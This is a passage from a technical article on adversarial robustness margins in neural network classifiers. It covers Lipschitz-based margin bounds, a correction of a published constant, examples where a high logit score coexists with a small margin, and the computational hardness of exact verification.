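| $s$ / ($\sqrt{2}$ × product of the layers' Frobenius norms) | 7.35 | 0.096 |

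Near (2, 1) the network simply copies its inputs, so the Jacobian norm is 1 and the bound based on the ball is exact. Where $x_1$ is above 5, the first logit rises five times as fast. The classifier does nothing unusual near (2, 1), but a bound over the whole input space has to allow for the steep region anyway. (For an input space that is not convex, Sokolić and colleagues take the largest norm over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it.)

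The product bounds can be computed from the weights alone. By the chain rule, a network's Jacobian is the product of its layers' Jacobians, and the spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms. Sokolić and colleagues consider the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. None of these activation functions has a slope steeper than 1, and pooling over regions that don't overlap has a norm of at most 1, so the bound is just the product of the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices. Some other activation functions are slightly steeper, such as GELU, which has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.13 according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. Each layer that uses GELU therefore multiplies the bound by about 1.13.

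Multiplying the layers' norms can give a very loose bound on the network's sensitivity, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretched. If the first layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, together they leave positive inputs unchanged. But each layer has spectral norm 10, so the product of the norms is 100.

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is at least as large as the spectral norm, and the two are equal only when all rows point along the same line. Sokolić and colleagues compare them for square matrices whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1. Such a matrix preserves all lengths, so its spectral norm is 1, but with $M$ rows its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{M}$. For three such layers with 784 rows each, the spectral norms multiply to 1 and the Frobenius norms to 21,952.

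Other architectures raise the limit in other ways. A residual block, which adds its input to the output of a few layers, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 plus that of those layers, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. If the layers in each of 50 blocks together have a constant of 0.5, the limit for the whole stack is $1.5^{50}$, or about 640 million. In *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) derive a bound for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. A change to an early input passes through every later step, so the bound involves long products of Jacobians. If each step can stretch a change by 1%, a change to the first of 784 pixels could grow about 2,400-fold by the end.

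### Correcting the published constant

Sokolić and colleagues multiply the gap between outputs by $\sqrt{2}$ to get their score, then divide the score by the Jacobian norm to get their bounds. The derivation above divides the gap by $\sqrt{2}$ instead, so their bounds are twice as large as they should be. The error is in their proof, which treats the vector $\sqrt{2}\,u_j$ as having length 1. Its length is 2, because $u_j$ has length $\sqrt{2}$.

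We can check this with a classifier that returns its two inputs as its logits, $f(x) = x$. At the input (1, 0), the score is 1 and the Jacobian norm is 1. The nearest tie is at (0.5, 0.5), a distance of 0.707. The corrected bound gives exactly this distance, $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.707$. The printed bound gives 1.414, which is too large because the classifier mislabels some inputs within that distance.

Later work agrees with the corrected constant. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, give a version for any $\ell_p$ norm:

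$$\gamma(x, y) \ge 2^{(1-p)/p}\,\frac{s(x)}{L_p},$$

where $L_p$ is a Lipschitz constant with both inputs and outputs measured in the $\ell_p$ norm. The factor in front is 1 for $p = 1$, $1/\sqrt{2}$ for $p = 2$, and approaches 1/2 as $p$ goes to infinity. These factors don't show which norm gives the larger margin, because $L_p$ changes with the norm too.

#### Why the product bounds survive for softmax

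The product bounds are correct as printed when the outputs are softmax values, the main case in the paper. Sokolić and colleagues assume only that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Nair proves that the smallest constant that works for all inputs is 1/2 in every $\ell_p$ norm. Softmax therefore halves the limit on the network's sensitivity, which makes up for the missing factor of two. Lim and colleagues use the same scaled score and also leave the 1/2 out of their denominator, so the two factors cancel in their bound too.

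The printed bounds that use the Jacobian itself don't benefit, because the Jacobian of the full network already includes softmax. For example, if softmax is applied to $f(x) = x$, then at the input (0.2, 0) the gap between the two probabilities is 0.0997, and the largest Jacobian norm between that input and the nearest tie is 0.5. The printed bound is 0.282, which exceeds the true margin of 0.1414, while the corrected bound is 0.141.

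Even a correct margin bound based on softmax outputs is limited, because the gap between two probabilities can never exceed 1. For $f(x) = x$ at the input (20, 0), the margin is 14.1. The bound based on logits gives exactly 14.1, but the softmax bound with a constant of 1/2 gives only 1.41, and it can't exceed that however far the input is from the boundary. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that considering the network before the softmax layer is enough, since softmax never changes the predicted class.

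#### The condition for a target margin

Suppose a designer wants every training example to have a margin larger than some target $\gamma$. By the corrected inequality, it is enough that

$$L < \frac{s(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma}$$

for every example. Sokolić and colleagues state four such conditions, one for each bound, but print the limit as $\gamma$ times the score instead of the score divided by $\gamma$. As printed, a larger target margin would permit a more sensitive network. With a score of 1 on their scale and a target of 10, the printed condition allows a Jacobian norm of up to 10, but their own bound requires it to be below 0.1. Their practical conclusion, that training should raise the scores while restraining the Jacobian or the weights, follows from the correct condition and not from the printed one.

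### Tighter bounds from the same score

The $\sqrt{2}$ inequality depends on the sensitivity of all logits together. Looking at the gaps directly often gives a better guarantee. Tsuzuku and colleagues do this by treating the last layer separately. If $w_i$ is the last layer's weight vector for class $i$ and $L_{\text{sub}}$ is a Lipschitz constant for everything before that layer, then

$$\gamma(x, y) \ge \min_{j \neq y} \frac{z_y - z_j}{L_{\text{sub}}\,\|w_y - w_j\|_2}.$$

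A linear classifier has nothing before its last layer, so $L_{\text{sub}} = 1$ and this bound equals the distance to the nearest boundary. In the three-class example, it gives the true margin of 1, while the $\sqrt{2}$ inequality gives $2/(\sqrt{2} \times 7.57)$, or 0.19. This is partly because the inequality divides the small gap to C by a sensitivity that includes much faster changes elsewhere. The spectral norm also counts changes that raise several logits together without changing the gaps between them.

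*Notes on Margin Training and Margin p-Values for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* measures changes to the input in the $\ell_2$ norm and changes to the output by the largest change in any single logit. If $L_\infty$ is the Lipschitz constant under these measures, the guaranteed margin is $s/(2L_\infty)$. The factor of 2 appears because an input change $\delta$ can lower one logit by up to $L_\infty\|\delta\|_2$ while raising another by the same amount.

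Either version can give the larger guarantee. For $f(x) = x$ at (1, 0), the $L_\infty$ version guarantees only 0.5, while the $\ell_2$ version guarantees 0.707. But if a linear classifier has 100 logits that all respond equally strongly to the same input direction, the $\ell_2$ constant is ten times $L_\infty$, and the guarantee from $L_\infty$ is about seven times larger. Both are valid lower bounds, so one can compute both and keep the larger.

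### What follows from a large or small score

A large score guarantees a large margin if the Lipschitz constant is known and small. With a score of 10 and $L = 2$, no perturbation shorter than 3.54 can change the class. With the same score and $L = 2000$, the guarantee only covers perturbations shorter than 0.00354.

The score guarantees a minimum margin only if $L$ is bounded. Multiplying all logits by ten multiplies both the score and $L$ by ten, so their ratio stays the same. For the same reason, the scores of two networks are a poor guide to which is more robust. Within a single network, a global $L$ is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by score also ranks them by guaranteed radius. The ranking by margin may differ, because some inputs may have margins far above their guaranteed radius.

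A small score does not prove that the margin is small, because the inequality gives only a lower bound on the margin. A classifier that always returns the logits 0.01 and 0 has a tiny score and an infinite margin for every input of the first class. An upper bound requires a *minimum* rate of change. If the gap to some rival keeps shrinking in some direction by at least $m$ per unit of distance until it closes, the margin is at most the initial gap divided by $m$.

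The inequality also gives an upper limit on the score, $s(x) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\gamma(x, y)$, so a high score requires either a large margin or a sensitive network. Images of different classes that lie close together have small margins, so a network can give them high scores only if it is sensitive. For example, Risse and colleagues measured an $\ell_2$ distance of 3.03 between the closest two MNIST images of different digits, so the margins of these two images add up to at most 3.03. If a network gives both images a score of 10, adding their inequalities gives $20 \le \sqrt{2} \times L \times 3.03$, so $L$ must be at least about 4.7.

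### The first-order estimate

The exact formula uses the average Jacobian along a path, which is unknown until someone has found the path. A common shortcut is to use the Jacobian at the input itself, as if the network were linear. The gap to class $j$ then changes by approximately $\nabla(z_y - z_j) \cdot \delta$, where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the input. The shortest move that closes a linear gap is the gap divided by the dual norm of its gradient, as in a linear classifier, so the estimate of the margin is

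$$\hat{\gamma}(x) = \min_{j \neq y} \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla (z_y - z_j)\|_*},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that measures perturbations.

If the runner-up is also the class with the nearest boundary, this is the score divided by the dual norm of its gradient. People often compute only that ratio because it takes one gradient instead of one per rival. In the three-class example, however, the ratio is 2, twice the true margin, because it leaves out class B.

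The estimate with all rivals is exact for linear classifiers, and for a ReLU network if the ball of radius $\hat{\gamma}$ lies within one of the regions where the network is linear. For example, in the small two-layer network above, the gap at (2, 1) is 1 and its gradient is (1, −1). The $\ell_2$ estimate is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$, and the ball of that radius lies in the region where both inputs are positive and $x_1$ is below 5, so the estimate equals the margin. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the dual norm of the gradient is 2, so the estimate is 0.5, which is also exact.

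If the ball extends beyond one linear region, the estimate can be too high or too low. It uses the slope at one point and ignores any steeper slopes nearby, so it is not a certificate. In $\ell_2$, the norm of a gap's gradient is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the Jacobian's spectral norm at that point, so the estimate is never smaller than $s/(\sqrt{2}\,\|J(x)\|_2)$. The guarantee replaces $\|J(x)\|_2$ with the largest spectral norm in a ball, which can lower this value but never raise it.

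### How loose the bounds are in trained networks

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured where the guarantee loses its strength in a small convolutional network for 28 × 28 images. In an ordinarily trained version, the median guaranteed radius was 0.012, while the median size of the adversarial perturbations they found was 0.97, about 80 times larger. They split this difference into three factors:

- Multiplying the layers' limits, instead of using the largest slope they could find anywhere in the network, made the guarantee 39.9 times smaller.
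- Using the largest slope anywhere, instead of near each input, cost a factor of 1.13.
- The remaining difference between the local guarantee and the perturbations they found was a factor of 1.82.

The split is approximate. A search can miss the steepest places, so the true Lipschitz constants may be higher than the estimates. That would make the factor of 39.9 smaller and the factor of 1.82 larger. The attack may also have missed shorter perturbations. Still, most of the loss seems to come from treating the layers separately. In a network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained to have a small Lipschitz constant relative to its scores, the three factors were only 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15.

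Massena and colleagues note another reason why Lipschitz guarantees are pessimistic. Such a guarantee must hold even if the logits move by up to $L\|\delta\|_2$ in any direction, including directly towards a tie. In a real network, there may be no change to the input that produces such a move.

#### The weight-normalised networks

Sokolić and colleagues tested how the quantities in their bounds change with a network's size. They trained fully connected networks with two to five layers on 5,000 MNIST images, with hidden layers of 784 to 4,704 units, and repeated each experiment five times. The networks used weight normalisation, which scales every row of a weight matrix to length 1. This fixes the Frobenius norm of each matrix at the square root of its number of rows throughout training.

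All the networks classified every training image correctly except the smallest network, which reached 99.6% accuracy. Test accuracy rose with both depth and width, and so did the lowest score on the training set. In the deeper networks, every training image scored close to $\sqrt{2}$, the maximum for the paper's softmax-based score.

The networks' sensitivity to their input, measured by the largest Jacobian norm at any training image, fell as the networks got deeper and wider. At the test images, the largest norm rose with depth and slightly with width.

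Unlike the accuracy, the bounds based on weights fall sharply with depth. With hidden layers of 784 units, each hidden weight matrix has a Frobenius norm of 28, and the last layer, with ten classes, has a norm of $\sqrt{10}$. The product of these norms is about 89 for a two-layer network and 1.9 million for a five-layer one. Since the score cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}$, the guaranteed radius is at most 0.016 for the two-layer network and 0.0000007 for the five-layer one. The spectral norms were much smaller but still above 1 in every network, and Sokolić and colleagues report that the product of the spectral norms also grew with depth.

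Sokolić and colleagues used margins to explain how well networks perform on new data. A smaller guaranteed margin gives a weaker guarantee about new data, so the bounds based on weights predict that deeper networks generalise worse, but the deeper networks in their tests generalised better. The rising norm at test images suggests that a bound over the whole input space is also too pessimistic, since it has to cover the point where the network's output changes fastest. Only the bound based on a ball around each training image fits the results, and Sokolić and colleagues propose that low sensitivity near the training images explains the better accuracy.

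This evidence is indirect, because the experiment did not measure any margins. It also measured the Jacobian only at the training images, not throughout the balls around them, so the norms could be higher a short distance away. This is a particular concern with softmax outputs. If the gap between the top two probabilities is 0.99, the spectral norm of softmax's own Jacobian is at most 0.02, against a maximum of 0.5. Some of the fall in sensitivity at the training images may therefore come from softmax flattening as scores approached their maximum, even if the logits remained just as sensitive. Softmax can become steep again as the input moves toward a decision boundary, where the probabilities of two classes become equal.

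## Why a large score can coexist with a small margin

Multiplying every logit $z_k(x)$ of any classifier by a function $c(x)$ that is positive at every input changes the score from $s(x)$ to $c(x)\,s(x)$ but leaves every margin unchanged, in any norm. All the logits at an input scale by the same factor, so the largest stays the largest and ties stay ties. Every input therefore keeps its class, so the decision regions and the margins stay the same.

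One can choose $c$ to give a correctly classified input any positive score, and can do this for many inputs at once. Suppose three inputs have margins of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 and scores of 1, 5 and 20, so the scores rank them by margin. Multiplying the scores by a continuous positive function $c$ that equals 20 at the first input, 1 at the second and 0.05 at the third changes them to 20, 5 and 1. The input with the smallest margin now has the highest score, although no boundary has moved.

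Only the sign of the score at an input constrains the margin. If the logits are continuous, a positive score means the classifier is correct throughout some ball around the input, but that ball can be any size. This is consistent with the inequality between score and margin, because multiplying the logits by a positive constant $c$ multiplies both the score and the Lipschitz constant by $c$.

Sokolić and colleagues note that a large score does not necessarily imply a large margin, and Lim and colleagues make the same point for recurrent networks. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, use this point to criticise training methods that identify vulnerable examples by their scores. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that multiplying the logits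 by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change the classifier's decisions. They prove that their attack finds the same adversarial example for all these versions of the classifier.

An input's largest logit can't in general be proportional to its distance from the decision boundary, because adding 100 to every logit raises the largest one by 100 without moving any boundary. Some papers still treat logits as distances. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026), for example, takes the distance to be proportional to the largest logit, which may hold roughly in a particular network.

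There are four separate reasons why a high score can accompany a small margin, and each has a simple example.

### Scale

A classifier that takes a single number $x$ and outputs logits $1000x$ and $-1000x$ has its boundary at $x = 0$. At $x = 0.01$ the logits are 10 and −10, so if the first class is correct, the score is 20 and the margin is 0.01. A classifier with logits $x$ and $-x$ has the same boundary and the same margin, but its score at this input is 0.02.

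Logits have no natural unit, so a score of 20 is not large or small in itself. The same problem affects distances inside a network. Goodfellow and colleagues tried perturbing the hidden layers instead of the images during training. When the hidden units had no upper limit, their activations became very large, which made a perturbation of fixed size small by comparison. This can happen without the images moving any farther from the decision boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that it is usually better to perturb the input.

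### A cliff on the way to the boundary

Now let the score be $20 \tanh(x/0.001)$, for example with logits of plus and minus $10 \tanh(x/0.001)$. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is almost flat except near zero. The boundary is again at $x = 0$, so the input $x = 0.01$ has a margin of 0.01. Its score is 20 to six decimal places. Here is how the score changes on the way to the boundary:

| Position $x$ | Score |
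|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20.00 |
| 0.005 | 20.00 |
| 0.003 | 19.90 |
| 0.002 | 19.28 |
| 0.001 | 15.23 |
| 0.0005 | 9.24 |
| 0 | 0 |

The score falls by only 0.1 over the first 70% of the distance to the boundary, and by 19.9 over the rest. At the starting point, the slope is about 0.00016, so the first-order estimate of the distance (the score divided by its slope) is about 120,000, which is 12 million times the true distance.

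The cliff example applies the general rescaling argument with a factor that varies with the input. If a classifier has the score $x$, multiplying its logits by $20\tanh(x/0.001)/x$ gives the score in the example, $20\tanh(x/0.001)$. The factor is positive everywhere if we set it to 20,000 at $x = 0$.

A ReLU network can produce a score that is completely flat except near the decision boundary. The score $20 - \max(20 - 20000x,\, 0)$ equals 20 for every $x$ above 0.001 and falls linearly to zero as $x$ decreases from 0.001 to 0. At $x = 0.01$ its slope is zero, so the first-order estimate of the margin is infinite.

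### Many inputs

Small changes to many inputs can add up, which an example with only one input cannot show. Consider a linear classifier for 32 × 32 colour images, which have 3,072 values each. Its two logits are $\frac{1}{2}(w \cdot x + b)$ and $-\frac{1}{2}(w \cdot x + b)$, where every weight is either 1 or −1. Suppose an image has a score of 20.

Changing one input value from 0 to 1 changes the score by only 1, so an attacker who edits values one at a time has to change at least 20 of them completely. But moving all 3072 values by about 0.0065 in the harmful direction also changes the score by 20. The $\ell_\infty$ margin is therefore $20/3072 \approx 0.0065$, or about 1.7/255, well below the usual perturbation size of 8/255. The $\ell_2$ margin is $20/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.36$, also below the usual 0.5.

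If each value instead moves up or down by 0.0065 at random, the change in the score has a standard deviation of only 0.36, so a random change would have to be 55 standard deviations from the average to reach the boundary. Someone who tested this classifier with random noise would conclude that the image was extremely safe.

Whether larger images have smaller margins depends on how the weights change as the number of inputs $n$ grows. If the weights stay at 1, the $\ell_\infty$ margin for a given score falls in proportion to $1/n$. But networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights, to keep the outputs at a reasonable size. With weights of size $1/\sqrt{n}$, the $\ell_1$ norm is $n \times 1/\sqrt{n} = \sqrt{n}$, so the $\ell_\infty$ margin for a given score falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the $\ell_2$ margin stays the same.

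*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves a similar result for many standard deep architectures. Before training, the $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradient grows as $\sqrt{n}$, however the layers are arranged. In the paper's experiments, regularising with attacked images made the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability independent of input size, which suggests that this growth is not inevitable after training.

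Trained networks also provide some evidence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the average $\ell_2$ size of the perturbations that changed a network's answer, as a share of the image's size. It was 20% for a small convolutional network on MNIST, 3% for a similar one on CIFAR-10, and 0.19% for GoogLeNet on photographs with about 150,000 values. However, these networks and tasks differ in many ways besides the number of inputs.

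*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) isolates the effect better by using the same kinds of images at several resolutions. When the VegSeed images grew from 64 to 400 pixels on a side, the average squared change per value needed to fool the classifier fell by a factor of 15.4, so the typical change per value fell by a factor of about 3.9. But the number of values rose 39-fold, so the $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation rose by about 60%. The paper concludes that adversarial examples become easier to craft at higher resolution, which is true for the change per value but not for the $\ell_2$ size.

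### The wrong rival

The score depends only on the runner-up, which in the earlier example with classes A, B and C was twice as far away as the nearest boundary. The difference can be much larger. Take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and three logits:

$$z_1 = 0, \qquad z_2 = -1 + 0.1x_1, \qquad z_3 = -5 + 10x_2.$$

At the origin, the logits are 0, −1 and −5. If the first class is correct, the score is 1, which is its lead over the second class. The second logit rises by only 0.1 per unit of distance, so it takes a move of 10 to equal the first. The third logit starts 5 below the first but rises by 10 per unit, so it equals the first after a move of 0.5. The margin is therefore 0.5, although softmax gives the third class a probability of only 0.5%. Multiplying all three logits by 20 would raise the score to 20 without changing these distances.

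There may be no perturbation that makes the runner-up win. This would be the case if $z_2$ were always −1, even though the second class would still determine the score at the origin.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues choose the rival class with the nearest decision boundary instead of the one with the smallest score gap, and the boundary attack by Croce and Hein repeats this choice at each step using the current gradients. Which rival is nearest can depend on the norm. Suppose one rival has a score gap of 4 and a weight difference of (4, 0), and another has a score gap of 6 and a weight difference of (4, 4). The first is nearer in $\ell_2$, at a distance of 1 compared with 1.06, but the second is nearer in $\ell_\infty$, at 0.75 compared with 1.

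The VegSeed experiment gives a rough idea of how much the choice of rival matters in practice. It compared perturbations that led to any wrong class with those that led to a particular one. After converting squared error to distance, reaching a particular class took, on average, a change about twice as large at 64 pixels and 1.5 times as large at 400 pixels. The factor of 20 in the example above may therefore be unusual, though these averages could hide larger differences for individual images.

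### Confidence at a point does not imply stability around it

*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about what we can infer from the logits at one input about its neighbourhood. The theorem involves the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the softmax output for the correct class. Most classifiers are trained by minimising this loss.

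For any positive thresholds $\tau$, $\varepsilon$ and $C$, however extreme, there is a two-class classifier and an input $x_0$ with a score above $\tau$, a loss below $\varepsilon$ and a local Lipschitz constant above $C$. In other words, the classifier can be as confident as one likes at an input while its logits change as fast as one likes around it. The proof builds such a classifier:

1. Choose a direction $u$ of length 1, and let the logits be $f_1(x) = A - n\,(x - x_0)\cdot u$ and $f_2(x) = 0$, where $A$ and $n$ are positive numbers.
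2. At $x_0$, the score is $A$ and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-A})$, which approaches zero as $A$ grows. A large enough $A$ therefore meets the first two conditions.
3. Moving a distance $t$ along $u$ changes the first logit by $nt$, so the local Lipschitz constant is at least $n$ in any ball around $x_0$. Choosing $n$ above $C$ meets the third condition.

The theorem is correct, but it does not involve the margin, and steep logits alone do not imply a nearby boundary. In this construction the boundary is where $A - nt = 0$, so the margin is $A/n$. Suppose the thresholds are $\tau = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $C = 100$. With $n = 101$, both $A = 20$ and $A = 20{,}000$ satisfy all three, but the margin is about 0.2 in the first case and about 198 in the second.

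To conclude that the margin is below $\rho$, we need $n$ to exceed $A/\rho$. Since we fix $A$ before $n$ in the proof, we can choose $n$ larger than both $C$ and $A/\rho$. With $A = 20$ and $\rho = 0.01$, for example, any $n$ above both $C$ and 2,000 is enough. This gives a stronger theorem, in which the score can be arbitrarily large and the margin arbitrarily small.

For classifiers in general, comparing the steepness with the score is still not enough, because the steepness may not lead to a boundary. Here are three pairs of logits for a single input number $t$. Each has a score of 20 at $t = 0$, a local Lipschitz constant of at least 1,000 and an infinite margin:

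- $20 + 1000t$ and $1000t$, which rise together, so the gap is always 20
- $20 + 1000|t|$ and 0, where the gap grows in both directions
- $20 + \sin(1000t)$ and 0, where the gap falls steeply but never goes below 19

The margin is small only if a small change to the input can close the whole gap between the correct class's logit and some other class's logit. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a related condition that holds for any classifier and any alteration to an image. If the alteration changes the predicted class, then the change in the originally highest logit plus the largest change in any other logit must be at least the original gap between the top two.

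The sine example fails this test because its logits never move by more than 1. The example in which both logits rise together passes because its logits can move any distance, but its class never changes. The condition is therefore necessary for a change of class but not sufficient.

#### Choosing training examples by score or by sensitivity

Asante and colleagues use their theorem to motivate a faster form of adversarial training. Attacking every training image is slow, so they attack only a fraction of each batch and train on the rest unchanged. To choose which images to attack, they alter each one in a way that should not change its class, for example by flipping it or erasing part of it. They then divide the change in the logits by the change in the image and attack the images with the largest ratios.

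They compared this with choosing images by score and at random. The table gives robust accuracy against a 50-step gradient attack when 20% of the images in each batch were attacked during training. Tiny-ImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Chosen at random | Chosen by score | Chosen by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.8% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 31.9% | 38.5% |
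| CIFAR-100 | 10.2% | 12.8% | 18.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8.8% | 5.9% | 12.9% |

Choosing images by score was clearly better than chance only on CIFAR-100, and it was worse than chance on Tiny-ImageNet. This fits the idea that scores are a poor guide to which images are vulnerable, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment measured the networks' accuracy after training, not the margins of the chosen images.

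The sensitivity ratio doesn't measure margin either. It leaves out the score, so in the theorem's construction a step along $u$ gives the same ratio whether the boundary is 0.2 or 198 away. Flipping or erasing parts of an image can also move it much farther in pixel distance than the perturbations the network is supposed to resist.

### Three attempts to correct the score

A simple correction might make the raw score a reliable guide to the margin. The table below applies three common corrections to the four examples, with all distances in $\ell_2$. The weight-norm column gives the score divided by $\sqrt{2}$ times the product of the layers' spectral norms, and the last column gives the score divided by the norm of its gradient at the input.

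| Example | Score | Softmax confidence | Divided by weight norms | Divided by gradient norm | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 20 | 99.9999998% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cliff | 20 | 99.9999998% | 0.001 | about 120,000 | 0.01 |
| Many inputs | 20 | 99.9999998% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Wrong rival | 1 | 73% | 0.07 | 10 | 0.5 |

#### Dividing by weight norms

Dividing the score by the norm of the weights fully removes the problem of scale, because multiplying the last layer's weights by 1,000 multiplies the score and the norm by the same amount. It also corrects for the number of inputs, provided that the norm of the weights is dual to the norm of the perturbation. In this example, dividing by the $\ell_2$ norm gives 0.36, which is the correct $\ell_2$ margin but 55 times the true $\ell_\infty$ margin. The right divisor for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations is the $\ell_1$ norm, 3,072.

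For the cliff and the wrong rival, the correction replaces a dangerous overestimate of the margin with a safe underestimate, which is too small by a factor of 10 for the cliff and 7 for the wrong rival. A large corrected value guarantees a large margin, but we can conclude little from a small one.

One reason is that different weights can produce the same classifier. Consider a linear network with one hidden unit that computes $x$ and outputs logits of $x$ and $-x$. At $x = 5$ the score is 10, and the margin and corrected score are both 5. Now add a second hidden unit with an incoming weight of 1,000 and outgoing weights of zero. The outputs and the margin stay the same, but the corrected score falls to 0.005.

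Goodfellow and colleagues encountered this pessimism when they penalised the size of the weights during training. They point out that weight penalties overestimate the damage from perturbations, because one perturbation usually can't line up with the weights of every class at once, and that the problem is worse in deep networks. On MNIST, they got good results from adversarial training with changes of 0.25 per pixel. But when they penalised the $\ell_1$ norm of the first layer's weights, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong, and the training error stayed above 5%.

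#### Using the softmax probability

Softmax removes none of the four problems. With two classes, the probability of the correct class is $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, which depends only on the score $s$ and ranks inputs in the same order. Scale also remains a problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that multiplying the logits by a large enough constant brings the probability of the winning class close to 1 without changing any decision. Such scaling can also mislead gradient-based attacks.

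No formula that uses only the logits at one input can determine the margin. For any classifier $f(x)$, the classifier $g(x) = f(1000x)$ has the same logits at $x_0/1000$ as $f$ has at $x_0$, but its boundaries are 1,000 times closer. A formula that uses only those logits therefore gives the same value in both cases, even though the margins differ.

This also rules out two more sophisticated measures. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* recommends an "energy" computed from all the logits, because it keeps growing after the softmax probability has levelled off near 1. Croce and Hein divide the score by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, which makes the result independent of scale. This helps guide an attack, which is their purpose, but the ratio is not in units of distance. In the wrong-rival example it is 0.2, and would still be 0.2 if every boundary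 were 1,000 times closer.

Softmax confidence can be misleading in a real network, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed by altering MNIST images by 0.25 per pixel. The network's wrong answers had an average confidence of 97.6%, and at that confidence the winning logit leads every other by at least 3.7. Yet most of these altered images were within 0.25 per pixel of an original that the network classified correctly, so the distance to a different class was at most 0.25 per pixel.

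#### Using the gradient at the input

The scale of the logits doesn't affect the first-order estimate, since multiplying them by a constant multiplies the score and its gradient equally. The estimate also accounts for the number of inputs if the gradient is measured in the dual of the norm used for perturbations. Considering only the runner-up, as in the table, can still select the wrong rival, but checking every rival gives the correct answer of 0.5.

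The cliff defeats this correction. The gradient measures the slope at the input, and the boundary depends on what happens farther away. There is a general version of this argument for two-class classifiers. Let $g$ be the gap between the two logits, and multiply both logits by the positive function $c(x) = e^{a \cdot (x - x_0)}$, where $a$ is any vector. Since $c(x_0) = 1$, the gap at $x_0$ does not change, but its gradient there becomes

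$$\nabla g(x_0) + g(x_0)\,a.$$

A suitable choice of $a$ makes this gradient equal to any vector, including zero. For example, if $g(x) = x$ and $x_0 = 0.01$, the choice $a = -100$ gives the new gap $x\,e^{-100(x - 0.01)}$. The score at $x_0$ is still 0.01 and the boundary is still at 0, but the slope at $x_0$ is now zero. The first-order estimate of the margin, which was exactly right for $g$, is now infinite. So even the score and its gradient together do not constrain the margin at a single input.

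The gradient is more informative at the boundary. There $g = 0$, so the extra term disappears, and multiplying the logits by $c$ changes only the gradient's length, not its direction. Xu and colleagues use this fact in a formula for how fast a margin grows or shrinks during training. The formula uses gradients at the nearest boundary point instead of at the input and divides one gradient by the size of another, so any rescaling of the logits cancels. The drawback is that one has to find that point first.

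### A small score with a large margin

A small score can also make a robust classification look fragile. Suppose the logits are $0.001x$ and $-0.001x$, and the input is $x = 5$. The score is 0.01 and the softmax confidence is 50.25%, but the boundary is at $x = 0$, so the margin is 5. The scale example had a score 2,000 times larger and a margin 500 times smaller.

Something similar may happen in real networks. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) found that adversarially trained image classifiers with high robust accuracy were significantly less overconfident than ordinary ones, even on unaltered images. Choosing the network with the more confident outputs could therefore mean choosing the less robust one. Grabinski and colleagues found that confidence also depends strongly on a network's activation functions and pooling layers.

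## How the margin is computed or bounded

The score and gradient at one input do not determine the margin, so finding it requires examining how the network behaves farther from that input. Computing the margin exactly can take impractically long for a deep network, so most methods compute a bound instead. The distance from the input to an adversarial example is an upper bound on the margin, and a certificate gives a lower bound.

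### Why the exact margin is hard to find

Verification asks whether a classifier gives the correct class everywhere in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around an input. If we could compute margins quickly, we could answer this by comparing the margin with $\varepsilon$. Conversely, if we could verify quickly for every $\varepsilon$, we could find the margin by binary search.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) cite this result in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* to explain why complete verification is infeasible for the large networks typically used.

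*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set that illustrates the difficulty by turning 3-SAT puzzles into ReLU networks. Each puzzle lists conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false", and asks whether all the conditions can hold at once. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The example condition can become the hidden unit $\max(0, c - a - b)$, which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Other units detect inputs that are strictly between 0 and 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some choice of inputs in this range makes the network's outputs meet a stated requirement.

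The box is an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5. The largest instances in this test set have 100 variables, so the box has $2^{100}$ corners, or about $10^{30}$. A verifier that was fast on every such network would also solve every 3-SAT instance quickly.

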